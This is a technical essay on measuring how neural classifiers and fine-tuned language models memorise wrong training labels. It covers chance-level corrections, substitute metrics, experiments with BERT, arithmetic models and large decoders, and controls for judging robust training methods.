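Under cross-entropy, the network at first predicted the clean label even for many of the corrupted images, so R rose although the network never saw those labels. Later R fell and M rose until the network had memorised the wrong labels. With early-learning regularisation, M stayed low and the network kept improving on both sets of images, as one would expect from the method's gradient.

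A linear classifier produced the same two patterns on 50 simulated points from two classes, again with 40% of the labels flipped. The proof for the linear case shows that if the two clusters are compact enough, R starts at about one half, the value expected from guessing between two classes, and passes 0.9999 early in training, before the classifier memorises everything.

The curves can also show whether a method prevents memorisation or only delays it. Liu and colleagues tried a more obvious regulariser, which penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions and their running average. With a small penalty, the network memorised the wrong labels much as it did under cross-entropy. A larger penalty delayed memorisation, which would have looked like success in a shorter experiment, but the network then overfitted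 its own early predictions, both right and wrong, and eventually memorised the wrong labels.

### Numbers for a small network

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured M and R after every epoch in 89 training runs for *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and a small network with two hidden layers and about 670,000 weights. In most runs, they replaced a fixed share of the labels in each class with random wrong labels, then trained for 200 epochs. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise rate.

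| Noise rate | R at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (average epoch) | Epoch at which M reaches 50% | M at epoch 200 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | 18.2 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | 20.1 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | 20.9 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | 23.2 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, M was at most 3% at each of these noise rates. Training accuracy with 20% noise was 79.0% at that point, so by the formula above clean fit was already about 98%. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and M reached 10% only around epochs 10 to 12. By the end of training, the network had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels at every noise rate.

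The third group, predictions that match neither label, can be large in the middle of training. With 80% noise, it grew to 36% of the corrupted images around epoch 16 and shrank to 3% by epoch 200. During that period, the network had stopped predicting the clean labels of many images without having memorised their wrong labels. Using the fall in R alone to measure memorisation would therefore have overstated it.

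Replacing every label with a wrong one does not make the labels random, because they still depend on what the image shows. When Baygorrea and Gomes did this in their runs with a noise rate of 100%, the final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. The network had learned from labels that always named a digit the image did not show. When they drew the labels at random from all ten digits, so that some were correct by chance, test accuracy was 10.1%.

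These results come from a small network trained from random weights on simple images with simulated noise. The epochs at which M began to rise are unlikely to carry over to a pre-trained model, which may train for only three to ten epochs. Another 280 runs, which Baygorrea and Gomes label exploratory, varied the data set, the type of noise and the optimiser but kept the same architecture. Their definitions still apply to any classifier, and one matters more for fine-tuned models than it did for the digits.

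### The chance level

Suppose a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative has memorised no individual labels and gets 15% of reviews wrong, whatever their observed labels. When it misclassifies a corrupted review, it predicts the observed label, because that is the only wrong label available. M is therefore about 15%, which looks like the start of memorisation on a memorisation curve.

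Baygorrea and Gomes call the value that M would have in this situation its chance level. For a corrupted example with clean class y and observed label ỹ, let m_y(ỹ) be the share of *all* training examples of class y that the model predicts as ỹ. The chance level, M_chance, is the average of m_y(ỹ) over the corrupted examples. It is what M would be if the model's predictions did not depend on which examples the experimenter had corrupted. The corrected value is

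κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance),

which is 0 when M is at its chance level and 1 when the model repeats every wrong label. The formula follows Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce.

For the film reviews, M and M_chance are both 15%, so κ is 0. Suppose the noise rate is 20% in both classes, and further training raises M to 40% while the model still gets 15% of the correctly labelled reviews wrong. The model then puts 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20% of all reviews in the wrong class. This is the chance level, so κ = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.25.

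The chance level rose from 15% to 20% because it also counts the corrupted reviews, including the memorised ones, so κ tends to understate partial memorisation. If a two-class model makes no ordinary mistakes and has memorised exactly half of the wrong labels at a noise rate of 20%, M is 0.5 but κ is only 0.44. κ is more dependable as a test of whether there is any memorisation. With two classes and the same noise rate in each, κ is 0 exactly when M equals the model's error rate on the correctly labelled examples, so comparing M with 1 − A is an equivalent test.

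With more classes, fewer ordinary errors match the observed label by chance. If the noise and the errors are both spread evenly over K classes, one error in K − 1 will match. A news classifier with four classes and an error rate of 6% would have a chance level of about 2%. Some text tasks are much harder. *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024), which introduced CleaR, reports results for BERT on SST-5, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled with five grades of sentiment. Even when fine-tuned on correct labels, the model got only 53.4% of the test sentences right. A model with that error rate on its training sentences would match about 12% of evenly spread wrong labels without having memorised any.

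The chance level is highest when the wrong labels are those the model would confuse with the correct ones anyway. Baygorrea and Gomes show this with pair-flip noise, which relabels each corrupted digit as the next digit up.

| Type of noise | Noise rate | M after one epoch | Chance level after one epoch | Epoch at which M reaches 10% | Epoch at which κ reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over wrong classes | 20% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 11.0 | 11.1 |
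| Uniform over wrong classes | 80% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Pair-flip | 10% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Pair-flip | 40% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 1.8 | 6.9 |

With 40% pair-flip noise, the network at first predicted the next digit up for some images in every class, whether or not those images carried that label. Memorisation appears to begin more than seven epochs earlier with 40% pair-flip noise than with 10% when M is uncorrected, but less than three epochs earlier after the correction. The correction makes little difference under uniform noise at these rates.

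Fine-tuned text classifiers often have few classes, and their real label errors tend to be confusions between similar classes, such as two types of name. These classifiers are therefore closer to the pair-flip rows of the table than to the uniform ones, so an uncorrected M of 10% or 20% is weak evidence that such a model has memorised anything. Baygorrea and Gomes also compute an information-based measure that has no chance level by construction, but like M and κ, it needs the clean labels.

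### Common substitutes for the memorised fraction

Instead of M, papers often report a quantity that is easier to obtain or already in the training log. Three common ones are the loss on corrupted examples, the gap between the scores on observed and clean labels, and the gap between the best and final test accuracy.

Kim and colleagues gave 60% of the SST-5 training sentences a wrong label and plotted the training loss separately for the correctly labelled and corrupted sentences, using full fine-tuning and three parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA. The parameter-efficient methods had trouble fitting the wrong labels, which is the evidence for the claim that their limited capacity protects them. They also had a higher loss on the correctly labelled sentences than they did when all the labels were correct. A single loss curve for the whole training set would not have shown this lower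 clean fit.

The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the observed label, while M depends only on which label has the highest probability, so the same average loss can occur with very different values of M. For example, if a model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 on nine of ten corrupted examples and 0.0001 on the tenth, M is 90% and the average loss is 0.93, mostly because the tenth example has a loss of 9.2. If the model instead gives the wrong label a probability of 0.395 and the clean label 0.605 on all ten examples, the average loss is still 0.93, but M is 0%.

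Loss also depends on the model's overall confidence. Multiplying all its logits by the same positive number changes the loss but not its predictions. This complicates comparisons of robust methods, since several of them work by changing the model's confidence. A higher loss on corrupted examples under such a method may come from less confident predictions that are still wrong. Later in their paper, Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the shares of correct and wrong labels that each model had memorised after fine-tuning.

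Merdjanovska and colleagues measured memorisation in named entity recognition as the difference between two F1 scores on the training sentences, one against the noisy labels and one against the corrected labels. They computed both scores after every epoch. The measure works for real errors as well as simulated ones, provided that somebody has corrected the data.

For plain accuracy, the difference has a simple form. Both scores contain the same contribution from the correctly labelled examples, so it cancels and leaves

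accuracy on observed labels − accuracy on clean labels = r × (M − R).

The gap is therefore negative while the model retains more clean labels than it has memorised wrong ones. A negative gap doesn't rule out memorisation. In the news example, the gap is −16.8 points after epoch 1, −17.4 after epoch 2 and −5.4 after epoch 3, when the model has already memorised 700 wrong labels. A gap of zero means only that M and R are equal, and both could be 5% or 50%. The gap no longer depends on clean fit.

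The size of the gap also depends on the noise rate, r. When a model reproduces all the observed labels, M is 1, R is 0 and the gap equals r. Something similar holds for F1, because Merdjanovska and colleagues define the noise level as 100 minus the F1 score of the noisy labels against the clean ones. Full memorisation therefore gives a gap of 5.5 points on the expert labels and 31.3 points on the labels from knowledge bases. Comparing the two curves without dividing by the noise level would suggest that the model had memorised the knowledge-base errors far more thoroughly, even if it had fully memorised both sets of errors.

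The sign of the gap is still informative. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a negative gap in the early epochs with simulated noise but never with real errors, so they could tell that the model fitted real errors from the start. When the gap is computed from F1, a negative value means only roughly that R is above M, because F1 counts whole names, and a name that the annotator left out has no observed label in the ordinary sense.

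**The gap between peak and final test accuracy.** Kim and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy at any epoch and its average over the last few epochs, and treat a smaller gap as a sign that the method handles noisy labels better. On SST-5 with 60% noise, full fine-tuning fell from a peak of 47.9% to a final average of 35.5%, while LoRA fell from 48.2% to 46.1%. Together with the loss curves, this makes it likely that LoRA memorised fewer wrong labels. The smaller gap alone could also mean that LoRA memorised as many wrong labels but that they did less damage to its other predictions.

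The gap measures damage, which can vary widely for the same amount of memorisation. In the runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, M ended between 96% and 98% at every noise rate from 20% to 80%, but test accuracy fell from its best to its final value by 12 points at 20% noise and by 66 points at 80%.

Memorisation can also leave test accuracy unchanged, as it did in the addition models of Du and colleagues, so comparing peak with final test accuracy would miss it there. Plotting separate curves for the wrong answers used in training and the correct answers to the same sums shows the memorisation. By step 4,000 the models answered nearly all of these sums correctly, although they had never seen the correct answers in training. They later switched to the wrong ones.

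*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes arithmetic models that quickly reached 100% training accuracy but improved on test examples only much later. These models fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, and the difference was larger when there were fewer wrong labels. Liu and colleagues' curves show the reverse order. Because test accuracy improved after the models had memorised the errors, the gap between peak and final accuracy does not reveal this memorisation either.

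Label errors can harm a model even when the gap is small. When Merdjanovska and colleagues trained a model on the expert labels for ten epochs, its final F1 on the clean test set was 89.84. Picking the best epoch on the test set, which nobody could do in practice, gave 89.88, only 0.04 points higher. The same model trained on corrected labels scored 93.99, so the errors had already lowered F1 by about four points at the best epoch.

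## Memorisation curves of fine-tuned models trained without protection

A low memorised fraction can be credited to a robust method only if ordinary fine-tuning would have produced a higher one. The shape of the curve under ordinary fine-tuning depends heavily on the kind of label error. Language models tend not to fit randomly shuffled labels for a few epochs, but they can start to fit real annotation errors within the first epoch.

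### Shuffled labels

Tänzer and colleagues tracked BERT as it learned to recognise names in CoNLL-2003 with up to 50% of the training labels randomly shuffled. They recorded F1 on the training and validation sentences, and BERT's accuracy on the corrupted words alone, scored against the observed labels. This accuracy amounts to the fraction of corrupted labels that BERT memorised.

Training went through three phases. In the fitting phase, training and validation F1 both rose quickly as BERT learned patterns that explained most of the labels. In the settling phase, both scores levelled off, and BERT still matched the wrong labels less often than random guesses would have. In the memorisation phase, training F1 climbed again, validation F1 fell, and BERT began to predict the wrong labels.

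The settling phase was shorter when there was more noise. During this phase, 30% noise lowered BERT's validation F1 by only 0.9%. At every noise level, BERT stopped learning new examples in the third and fourth epochs. In the last epochs it learned mostly noise, and the memorised fraction rose in steps. Tänzer and colleagues take the steps as a sign that the wrong labels had no pattern in common, so BERT could learn them only by going over the same examples repeatedly.

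Many people fine-tune for three or four epochs. With shuffled labels and the settings used here, BERT would still be in the settling phase after that many epochs, so a robust method compared with it would have almost no memorisation to prevent. A useful baseline has to run until the unprotected model memorises. How long this takes depends on the learning rate, which was fairly high here (10⁻⁴).

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other pre-trained language models, went through the same phases, and RoBERTa took longest to start fitting the noise. A BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase. Its training score and accuracy on the corrupted words both rose continuously, and its overall performance was lower. Pre-training therefore accounts for most of the delay in memorisation, at least for this task.

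Pre-training also made BERT's learning more stable. Tänzer and colleagues counted the training examples that each model classified correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. In CoNLL-2003, this happened at least once to about 3% of the examples for pre-trained BERT, compared with about 10% for BERT without pre-training and 71% for an older recurrent network.

Pre-training did not have this effect on images. Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned an image network, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with the same optimiser and settings as BERT. Its training score kept rising while its validation score levelled off or fell, with no clear settling phase. They conclude that it memorised wrong labels immediately. The evidence is weaker than for BERT because they report only overall training and validation scores, with no separate curve for the mislabelled images. The settings were also chosen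 for BERT, and a lower learning rate might have lengthened the early phase.

### Real errors on the same sentences

Merdjanovska and colleagues assembled six noisy versions of CoNLL-2003 and made a simulated counterpart of each on the same sentences, which allows a direct comparison between real and simulated errors. They counted how often each class was mislabelled as each other class in the real version, then corrupted the clean labels at random at those rates. If an annotator often marked organisations as locations, the counterpart has about as many organisations marked as locations, but they are chosen at random.

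XLM-RoBERTa fitted the real errors from the first epoch. With simulated errors, it fitted mainly the clean labels early on and memorised the wrong ones much later. After 100 epochs, it reproduced both kinds of error almost perfectly.

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured only at the end of each epoch, and the first epoch took about 150 weight updates, so the curves could have missed a shorter early phase. They also found the same two patterns with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa, and with real label errors in German news articles, where the noise level was 16.2% for the original expert labels and 54% for labels from GPT-3.5.

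Merdjanovska and colleagues trained another small model, DistilBERT, on the crowd workers' labels, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones. Both versions overfitted the wrong labels early. Pre-training therefore did not protect against these errors, although it had protected BERT against shuffled labels.

The kind of error also affects how well the model performs on new text. The table gives the F1 on corrected test sentences after ten epochs. For comparison, the model scored 94.0 when trained on clean labels.

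| Source of the real errors | Noise level of the real labels | F1, real errors | F1, simulated at the real error rates | F1, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, best available label | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Knowledge bases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Heuristics and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
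| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |
| Average | | 74.4 | 76.9 | about 91 |

The average gap between real errors and their simulated counterparts is only 2.5 points, and it is reversed for the heuristics. The average probably understates the difference, because the simulated labels matched the real ones in word-level F1 but were noisier over whole names. For example, the simulated version of the knowledge-base labels had a noise level of 39.2%, compared with 31.3% for the real labels.

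Uniform noise did far less damage than either of the other two types. Only the middle column of scores preserves the rates at which annotators confuse particular classes, which suggests that these rates cause most of the damage. The choice of individual words to mislabel adds less to the test error, but it strongly affects when the model starts to fit the wrong labels.

### Why models learn plausible errors like patterns

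A model that cannot yet tell a group of similar examples apart minimises cross-entropy by giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in the group. It then predicts the group's most common label for every example, so whether it repeats a wrong label depends on how the errors are distributed among such groups.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 names, of which 500 have the wrong type. The names include 600 sports teams, whose correct label is "organisation". If the errors fall at random, about 30 teams have a wrong label. The model learns that teams are organisations and repeats none of the 30 wrong labels until it learns to recognise those particular teams. Now suppose instead that annotators have marked 400 of the 600 teams as locations because the teams are named after cities. The most common label for a team is then "location", so the model predicts it for all 600. It repeats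 the 400 wrong labels and mislabels the other 200 teams, without having memorised any individual team.

The noise rate is 5% in both cases. Under uniform noise, the clean label stays the most common one in every group as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. CoNLL-2003 has five classes (four types of name and a label for words that are not names), so the limit is 80%. If the errors are concentrated in one group, a much lower overall rate can change that group's most common label.

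The models' mistakes on the test set support this explanation. Most of the experts' labelling errors gave a name the wrong type, and wrong types made up 54.1% of the test errors of the model trained on their labels, compared with 29.6% for the model trained on clean labels. The errors in the labels from knowledge bases were mostly missed names, and missed names made up 64.6% of the test errors of the model trained on those labels, compared with 13.9% with clean labels. The models had never seen the test sentences, so they must have learned these error patterns as general rules.

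Merdjanovska and colleagues found that models trained on noisy labels often marked organisations as locations when the training set had mislabelled the same name. This happened consistently across the kinds of real noise, but not in models trained on clean labels. The models trained on noisy labels also missed many organisations, but so did the model trained on clean labels. Those names are hard to recognise, so a model would repeat some of the annotators' omissions even if it had learned nothing from them.

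A model that learns to label sports teams as locations would give the same answer for each team without having trained on it, so it has not memorised 400 labels in the strict sense. The memorised fraction still counts all 400. When the curve starts high with real noise, some of its height comes from shared rules and some may come from memorising individual examples, and the two F1 scores cannot separate these.

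Weak supervision is an extreme case, because rules such as keyword lists label the data automatically and so produce all the errors. For example, a rule that marks every review containing "great" as positive mislabels "a great disappointment". A model can learn this rule more easily than it can learn to judge sentiment, and then repeats the rule's mistakes along with its correct labels.

Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, compared wrong labels from weak supervision with uniform noise in BERT. On AG-News, a large set of news texts in four classes, replacing 70% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered test accuracy by about ten points. On a small set of Hausa texts, where automatic rules had mislabelled 50%, accuracy fell by up to 35 points. In several other data sets, Zhu found that pre-trained models often fitted the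 wrong labels from weak supervision faster than the correct ones.

Zhu also measured how well the training loss separated correct labels from wrong ones when early stopping ended training. A randomly chosen example with a wrong label had a larger loss than a randomly chosen example with a correct label 96% of the time on AG-News with 70% uniform noise, 77% of the time on a set of Yorùbá texts labelled by rules, and 65% of the time on the Hausa texts. Random guessing would give 50%. BERT therefore fitted correct and wrong labels at much more similar speeds when rules had produced the labels. The data sets also differ in language and size (108,000 training texts for AG-News and about 2,000 for Hausa), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

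### Two opposite results from arithmetic

In arithmetic, the distinction between a rule and an exception is exact. Du and colleagues used four-digit additions and gave 5% of the training sums answers that were wrong in every digit, so no partly correct calculation could produce them. The learning curves track only the first digit of the answer.

The retained fraction closely followed the accuracy on unseen sums and was nearly 100% by step 4,000. It began to fall only after step 5,000, when the memorised fraction began to rise. With 2,048 sums in each batch, step 5,000 comes after roughly 250 epochs, so the model had trained on each wrongly labelled sum about 250 times and was still answering nearly all of them correctly. It switched to the wrong answers during the remaining 350 epochs or so. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results.

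Du and colleagues saw the same order in a reasoning task, where models learned facts about invented people, such as who mentors whom, and answered questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When 5% of the training answers named a random wrong person, the models first learned to give the correct person for many of those questions and later switched to the wrong one. The fraction of those questions they answered correctly never reached 100%. The paper's analyses of the models' internals suggest that they still compute the correct answer after memorising the wrong one.

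The small two-layer networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* learned in the reverse order, fitting wrong answers before correct ones. The task was addition modulo 113, where results return to zero after 112. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with random wrong answers. The difference in speed was modest but appeared with several optimisers.

The paper explains this order by how each update affects the two groups of examples. Let g_c be the gradient of the total loss on the correctly labelled sums, g_n the gradient on the N_n wrongly labelled ones, and g_c + g_n the gradient that training follows. For a small step, the loss per wrongly labelled sum falls at a rate proportional to

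s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / N_n,

and the rate s_c for correctly labelled sums has the same form. At the start of training, g_c · g_n was negative, meaning that the two groups pulled the weights in partly opposite directions, but the loss still fell on both.

The paper attributes the faster progress on wrong answers to their small number, but this alone cannot account for it. The negative term g_c · g_n appears in both rates, and dividing it by the smaller N_n slows the wrong answers more. They can progress faster only if their effect on one another, g_n · g_n / N_n, is large enough to outweigh this.

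The paper also reports the effect for MNIST digits with 5% and 20% wrong labels, but chance explains those numbers. With 5% wrong labels, the network repeated 10.87% of the wrong labels after the first epoch and got only 2.86% of the correctly labelled images right. One error in nine matches the wrong label by chance, because there are nine possible wrong digits, so an error rate of 97.14% gives a match rate of 10.8% without any memorisation. The same calculation gives 6.0% after the second epoch, close to the measured 6.47%, and fits the results with 20% wrong labels equally well.

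The modular sums don't have this problem. With 113 possible answers, chance would match fewer than 1% of the wrong ones.

### Why the order differs

The table lists what each model learned first.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Wrong labels | Early behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tänzer and colleagues, names in news | pre-trained | shuffled | ignores the wrong labels |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues, names in news | pre-trained | simulated at real error rates | favours the clean labels |
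| Merdjanovska and colleagues, names in news | pre-trained | real | favours the wrong labels |
| Du and colleagues, four-digit addition | random | random wrong sums | gives the correct sums |
| *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, modular addition | random | random wrong sums | fits wrong sums slightly before correct ones |

The two arithmetic results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in what helps a model early in training. Du and colleagues split each number into digits, and the first digits of the two numbers give the first digit of the sum about half the time. A model can learn such partial rules quickly, and they improve its answers to all the sums, including the corrupted ones.

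In the modular task, each of the 113 numbers is a separate symbol with no digits to compare. Until the networks learn the rule, they have to memorise correct sums one by one, just like wrong ones, so even a small difference in the gradients can make them memorise the wrong ones faster.

The result also depends on batch size. The modular networks used the entire training set for every update, so each update pushed towards the same wrong answers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* notes that with small batches the wrong answers change from update to update, which weakens the effect and may remove it. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches (32 sentences for XLM-RoBERTa), so this result is probably weak evidence about fine-tuned models.

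A pre-trained model already represents names and topics in a way that lets the new task's correct labels reinforce one another, which would explain why BERT settled and its untrained copy did not. Pre-training gives no such advantage when the wrong labels follow a pattern of their own. For example, a team named after a city resembles both the other organisations and the other locations in the text, and a model that already represents these similarities can learn the annotators' confusion as quickly as the correct rule. Du and colleagues avoided pre-training because a pre-trained model might already be able to add. Such a model would probably give the correct sums from the start, but their experiments do not test this.

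Training length determines how much of the curve an experiment records. BERT's settling phase covered roughly the third and fourth epochs, while the addition models needed about 250 epochs before they began to memorise. After only ten epochs, an addition model would therefore look immune to wrong labels. Yet ten epochs of fine-tuning on real errors were enough to lower XLM-RoBERTa's test scores considerably.

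### Larger decoder models

The models in these experiments, such as BERT and RoBERTa, have at most a few hundred million weights and read a whole text at once to label it. Most current language models are decoders, which generate text one piece at a time, and often have billions of weights. Few published experiments trace the fraction of wrong labels that such a model memorises during fine-tuning, and the available results cover only part of the question.

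*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* gives test scores at the end of training for three decoders of different sizes. With 40% of the labels flipped in the Yelp sentiment task, accuracy was 75.51% for GPT-2 (124 million weights), 57.72% for Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and 85.13% for Llama-2 (7 billion). All three scored above 91% when trained on clean labels. Llama-2 lost the least accuracy, but we can't tell from final test scores whether it resisted the wrong labels or was only at an earlier point on a similar memorisation curve.

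*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on step-by-step solutions that ended in wrong answers, then asked them the same questions again. The 4-billion-weight model answered 34.6% of them correctly, up from about 13% before fine-tuning. It reached 36.4% when trained on correct solutions instead.

The paper concludes that the models learned the structure of the solutions and did not memorise the errors. The small difference fits this conclusion, since a model that repeated every wrong answer would have scored close to zero. But a score of 34.6% means the model got 65.4% of the questions wrong, and the paper's accuracy figures do not separate wrong answers it had seen in training from new mistakes. There is also only one measurement, at the end of training, so memorisation could still rise with further training.

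Systematic errors provide the clearest curves for a model of this size. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1, with 8 billion weights, to reproduce misconceptions, which are wrong rules that a student applies consistently, such as adding fractions by adding their numerators and their denominators. For many misconceptions, the share of problems on which the model applied the wrong rule rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, forming an S-shaped curve. Its ability to solve problems correctly fell over the same period. Models trained on correct solutions needed 2,000 examples per problem type to reach 90% accuracy. Many misconceptions needed far fewer examples, though some needed many more.

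Adding 200 to 400 correct examples to the training data quickly restored most of the model's lost accuracy on correct solving, but it still reproduced the misconception in 90 to 95% of the cases where it applied. A model would be expected to treat plausible label errors the same way, learning the wrong rule together with the conditions under which annotators follow it, and correct examples elsewhere in the data would not remove that rule. However, the misconception examples were wrong by design and made up at least half of the mixed data, a larger share of errors than in most real training sets.

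Other epoch-by-epoch curves for large decoders measure a different kind of memorisation, the word-for-word reproduction of training text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tracked this in a medical version of Llama-3 with 8 billion weights. The proportion of its clinical training text that the model could reproduce rose from 7.53% after epoch 7, when diagnostic accuracy peaked, to 11.61% after epoch 10, while accuracy declined. As with BERT, the best performance came before much of the memorisation. But the reproduced text was not wrong, so the curve does not show when a wrong diagnosis would have displaced a right one.

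Accuracy may also fail to reveal the change. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that test accuracy could stay stable while test perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds unseen text, rose rapidly. This happened across model and data set sizes, and the learning rate and number of epochs influenced it. Similarly, a model could memorise wrong labels while its test accuracy stays flat, as in the addition experiments.

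Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own answers when they match the label. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that correct answers can become more likely early in this training even for questions with wrong labels, because learning from the other questions carries over. The proposed method uses this early phase to replace a label when a different answer grows steadily more likely. The theorem does not settle whether a decoder fine-tuned on wrong labels goes through the same phase, because reward-based training never trains the model directly on the text of a wrong answer.

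## What a memorisation curve cannot show, and the controls that help

A robust method usually gives a lower or later curve than the ordinary training shown in the previous section, but this doesn't always mean that the model has become less prone to memorise. The method may slow all learning, or it may keep the wrong labels out of training. A high curve can also mislead, because a model that has learned a general rule may repeat wrong labels without having stored them.

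### Slow learning

In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) trained the same network with several losses on CIFAR-100 without adding any wrong labels. Final training accuracy was 99.97% with cross-entropy and 10.32% with mean absolute error, which in theory is one of the most robust losses. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 100, training accuracy with mean absolute error reached 98.67%.

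The number of classes matters because the mean absolute error, like generalised cross-entropy with q = 1, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p, the probability of the observed label. An example's weight is then p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. Under Ou and Zhang's approximation, an untrained network gives the observed label a probability of about 0.07 with ten classes and about 0.006 with 100. So the mean absolute error starts with a weight about ten times smaller on CIFAR-100 than with ten classes, and the learning rate falls to nearly zero before the network has learned much.

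When Ou and Zhang rescaled the weights to cancel this effect, test accuracy with correct labels rose from 3.69% to 70.97%. With 40% uniform noise, the rescaled loss reached 60.57%, compared with 39.92% for cross-entropy in earlier work. The mean absolute error therefore protects test accuracy, but a flat memorisation curve from the original loss would not have been evidence of that.

The training schedule can affect the memorisation of wrong labels in the same way as the choice of loss. When Ou and Zhang trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate for much longer than usual, the network eventually overfitted the wrong labels under the mean absolute error too. Cross-entropy appeared robust when they raised or lowered the learning rate.

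This may seem to contradict the theory, which says that the mean absolute error tolerates uniform noise. The loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for all K possible labels of an example add up to a constant, C. At a noise rate of η, the expected loss on an example with clean label y is

(1 − η) L(y) + η/(K − 1) × (C − L(y)) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(y) + constant.

As long as η is below (K − 1)/K, the model that minimises this also minimises the loss on clean labels. But like the proof for loss correction, this result applies to the whole distribution of noisy data. A large network can still bring the loss on a single training set to zero by fitting every observed label, and the theorem doesn't cover how long that takes.

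*Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that symmetric losses alone can change memorisation significantly. Ou and Zhang's MNIST runs suggest that the size of such a difference depends on when training stops. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) finds that many existing robust losses still overfit wrong labels.

### Comparing methods at the same clean fit

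Plotting M against clean fit instead of time removes much of the effect of learning speed. The table gives invented figures for a classifier trained on noisy labels, once normally and once with a robust method.

| Training | Epoch | Clean fit | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 80% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 88% | 18% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 95% | 46% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 98% | 85% |
| Robust method | 10 | 88% | 20% |

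After ten epochs, M is 20% with the robust method and 85% with ordinary training, but the robust method has a clean fit of only 88%. Ordinary training reached that clean fit after the second epoch with an M of 18%, so stopping it there would have given a slightly better result. A method that reached a clean fit of 95% with an M of 20% would be a real improvement, since ordinary training had memorised 46% of the wrong labels when it reached 95%.

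Clean fit does not determine M. In the earlier example with 10,000 news articles, clean fit was 97% after both the second and the third epoch, while M rose from 5% to 35%. A fair comparison sets a robust method against the lowest M that ordinary training reaches at the same or higher clean fit. Finding that point requires the true labels, so this baseline is an oracle and is hard to beat. A method that fails to beat it may still be useful to someone who can't tell when to stop training, but it has not changed which labels are easy for the model to learn.

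The experimenter should also train both models for longer. If the robust method in the table reached a clean fit of 95% at epoch 30 with an M of 46%, it would have followed the same path as ordinary training, but more slowly. The Kullback–Leibler penalty that Liu and colleagues tried behaved roughly this way. A reasonable minimum is to continue until the ordinary model has memorised nearly all the wrong labels and the robust model's clean fit has stopped rising.

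Both methods should also be tuned over the same number of learning rates, schedules and training lengths. Researchers often tune a new method carefully but run cross-entropy at its default settings. Changing the learning rate was enough to make cross-entropy look robust on MNIST, so some of the new method's advantage in such a comparison may come from tuning.

Becker and colleagues gave 10% of ImageNet's training images wrong labels and applied their penalty on identifying individual images. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on the correctly labelled images remained high even under strong penalties, and slow learning would have lowered both.

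### Errors that follow a pattern

In the earlier example of sports teams labelled as locations, M is high because the model learned the annotators' rule, and removing any one team from the training set would change nothing. The memorisation curve can't distinguish learning a rule from memorisation because it covers only training examples.

Held-out examples can separate memorised wrong labels from those the model predicts through learned rules or ordinary mistakes. Before training, the experimenter sets aside a random 30% of the noisy data, and afterwards computes the share of its wrong labels that the model predicts. Suppose this share is 45%, while M, the same share on the training examples, is 60%. Then learned rules and ordinary mistakes can account for 45 points, and only the other 15 require the model to have seen the particular examples. With simulated noise, the experimenter can instead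 draw fresh labels for the test set by the same random rule. With real noise, the held-out data already has labels from the same annotators, so the check requires only setting aside some training data and making the corrections that M requires anyway.

Another check needs no held-out data. The experimenter keeps the trained model's predictions, shuffles the observed labels among examples with the same clean label, and recomputes M. Shuffling preserves how often each class was mislabelled as each other class but breaks the link between a label and its example. The average M over many shuffles is the chance level from the earlier section, and the spread shows whether the original M differs from this level by more than luck would produce.

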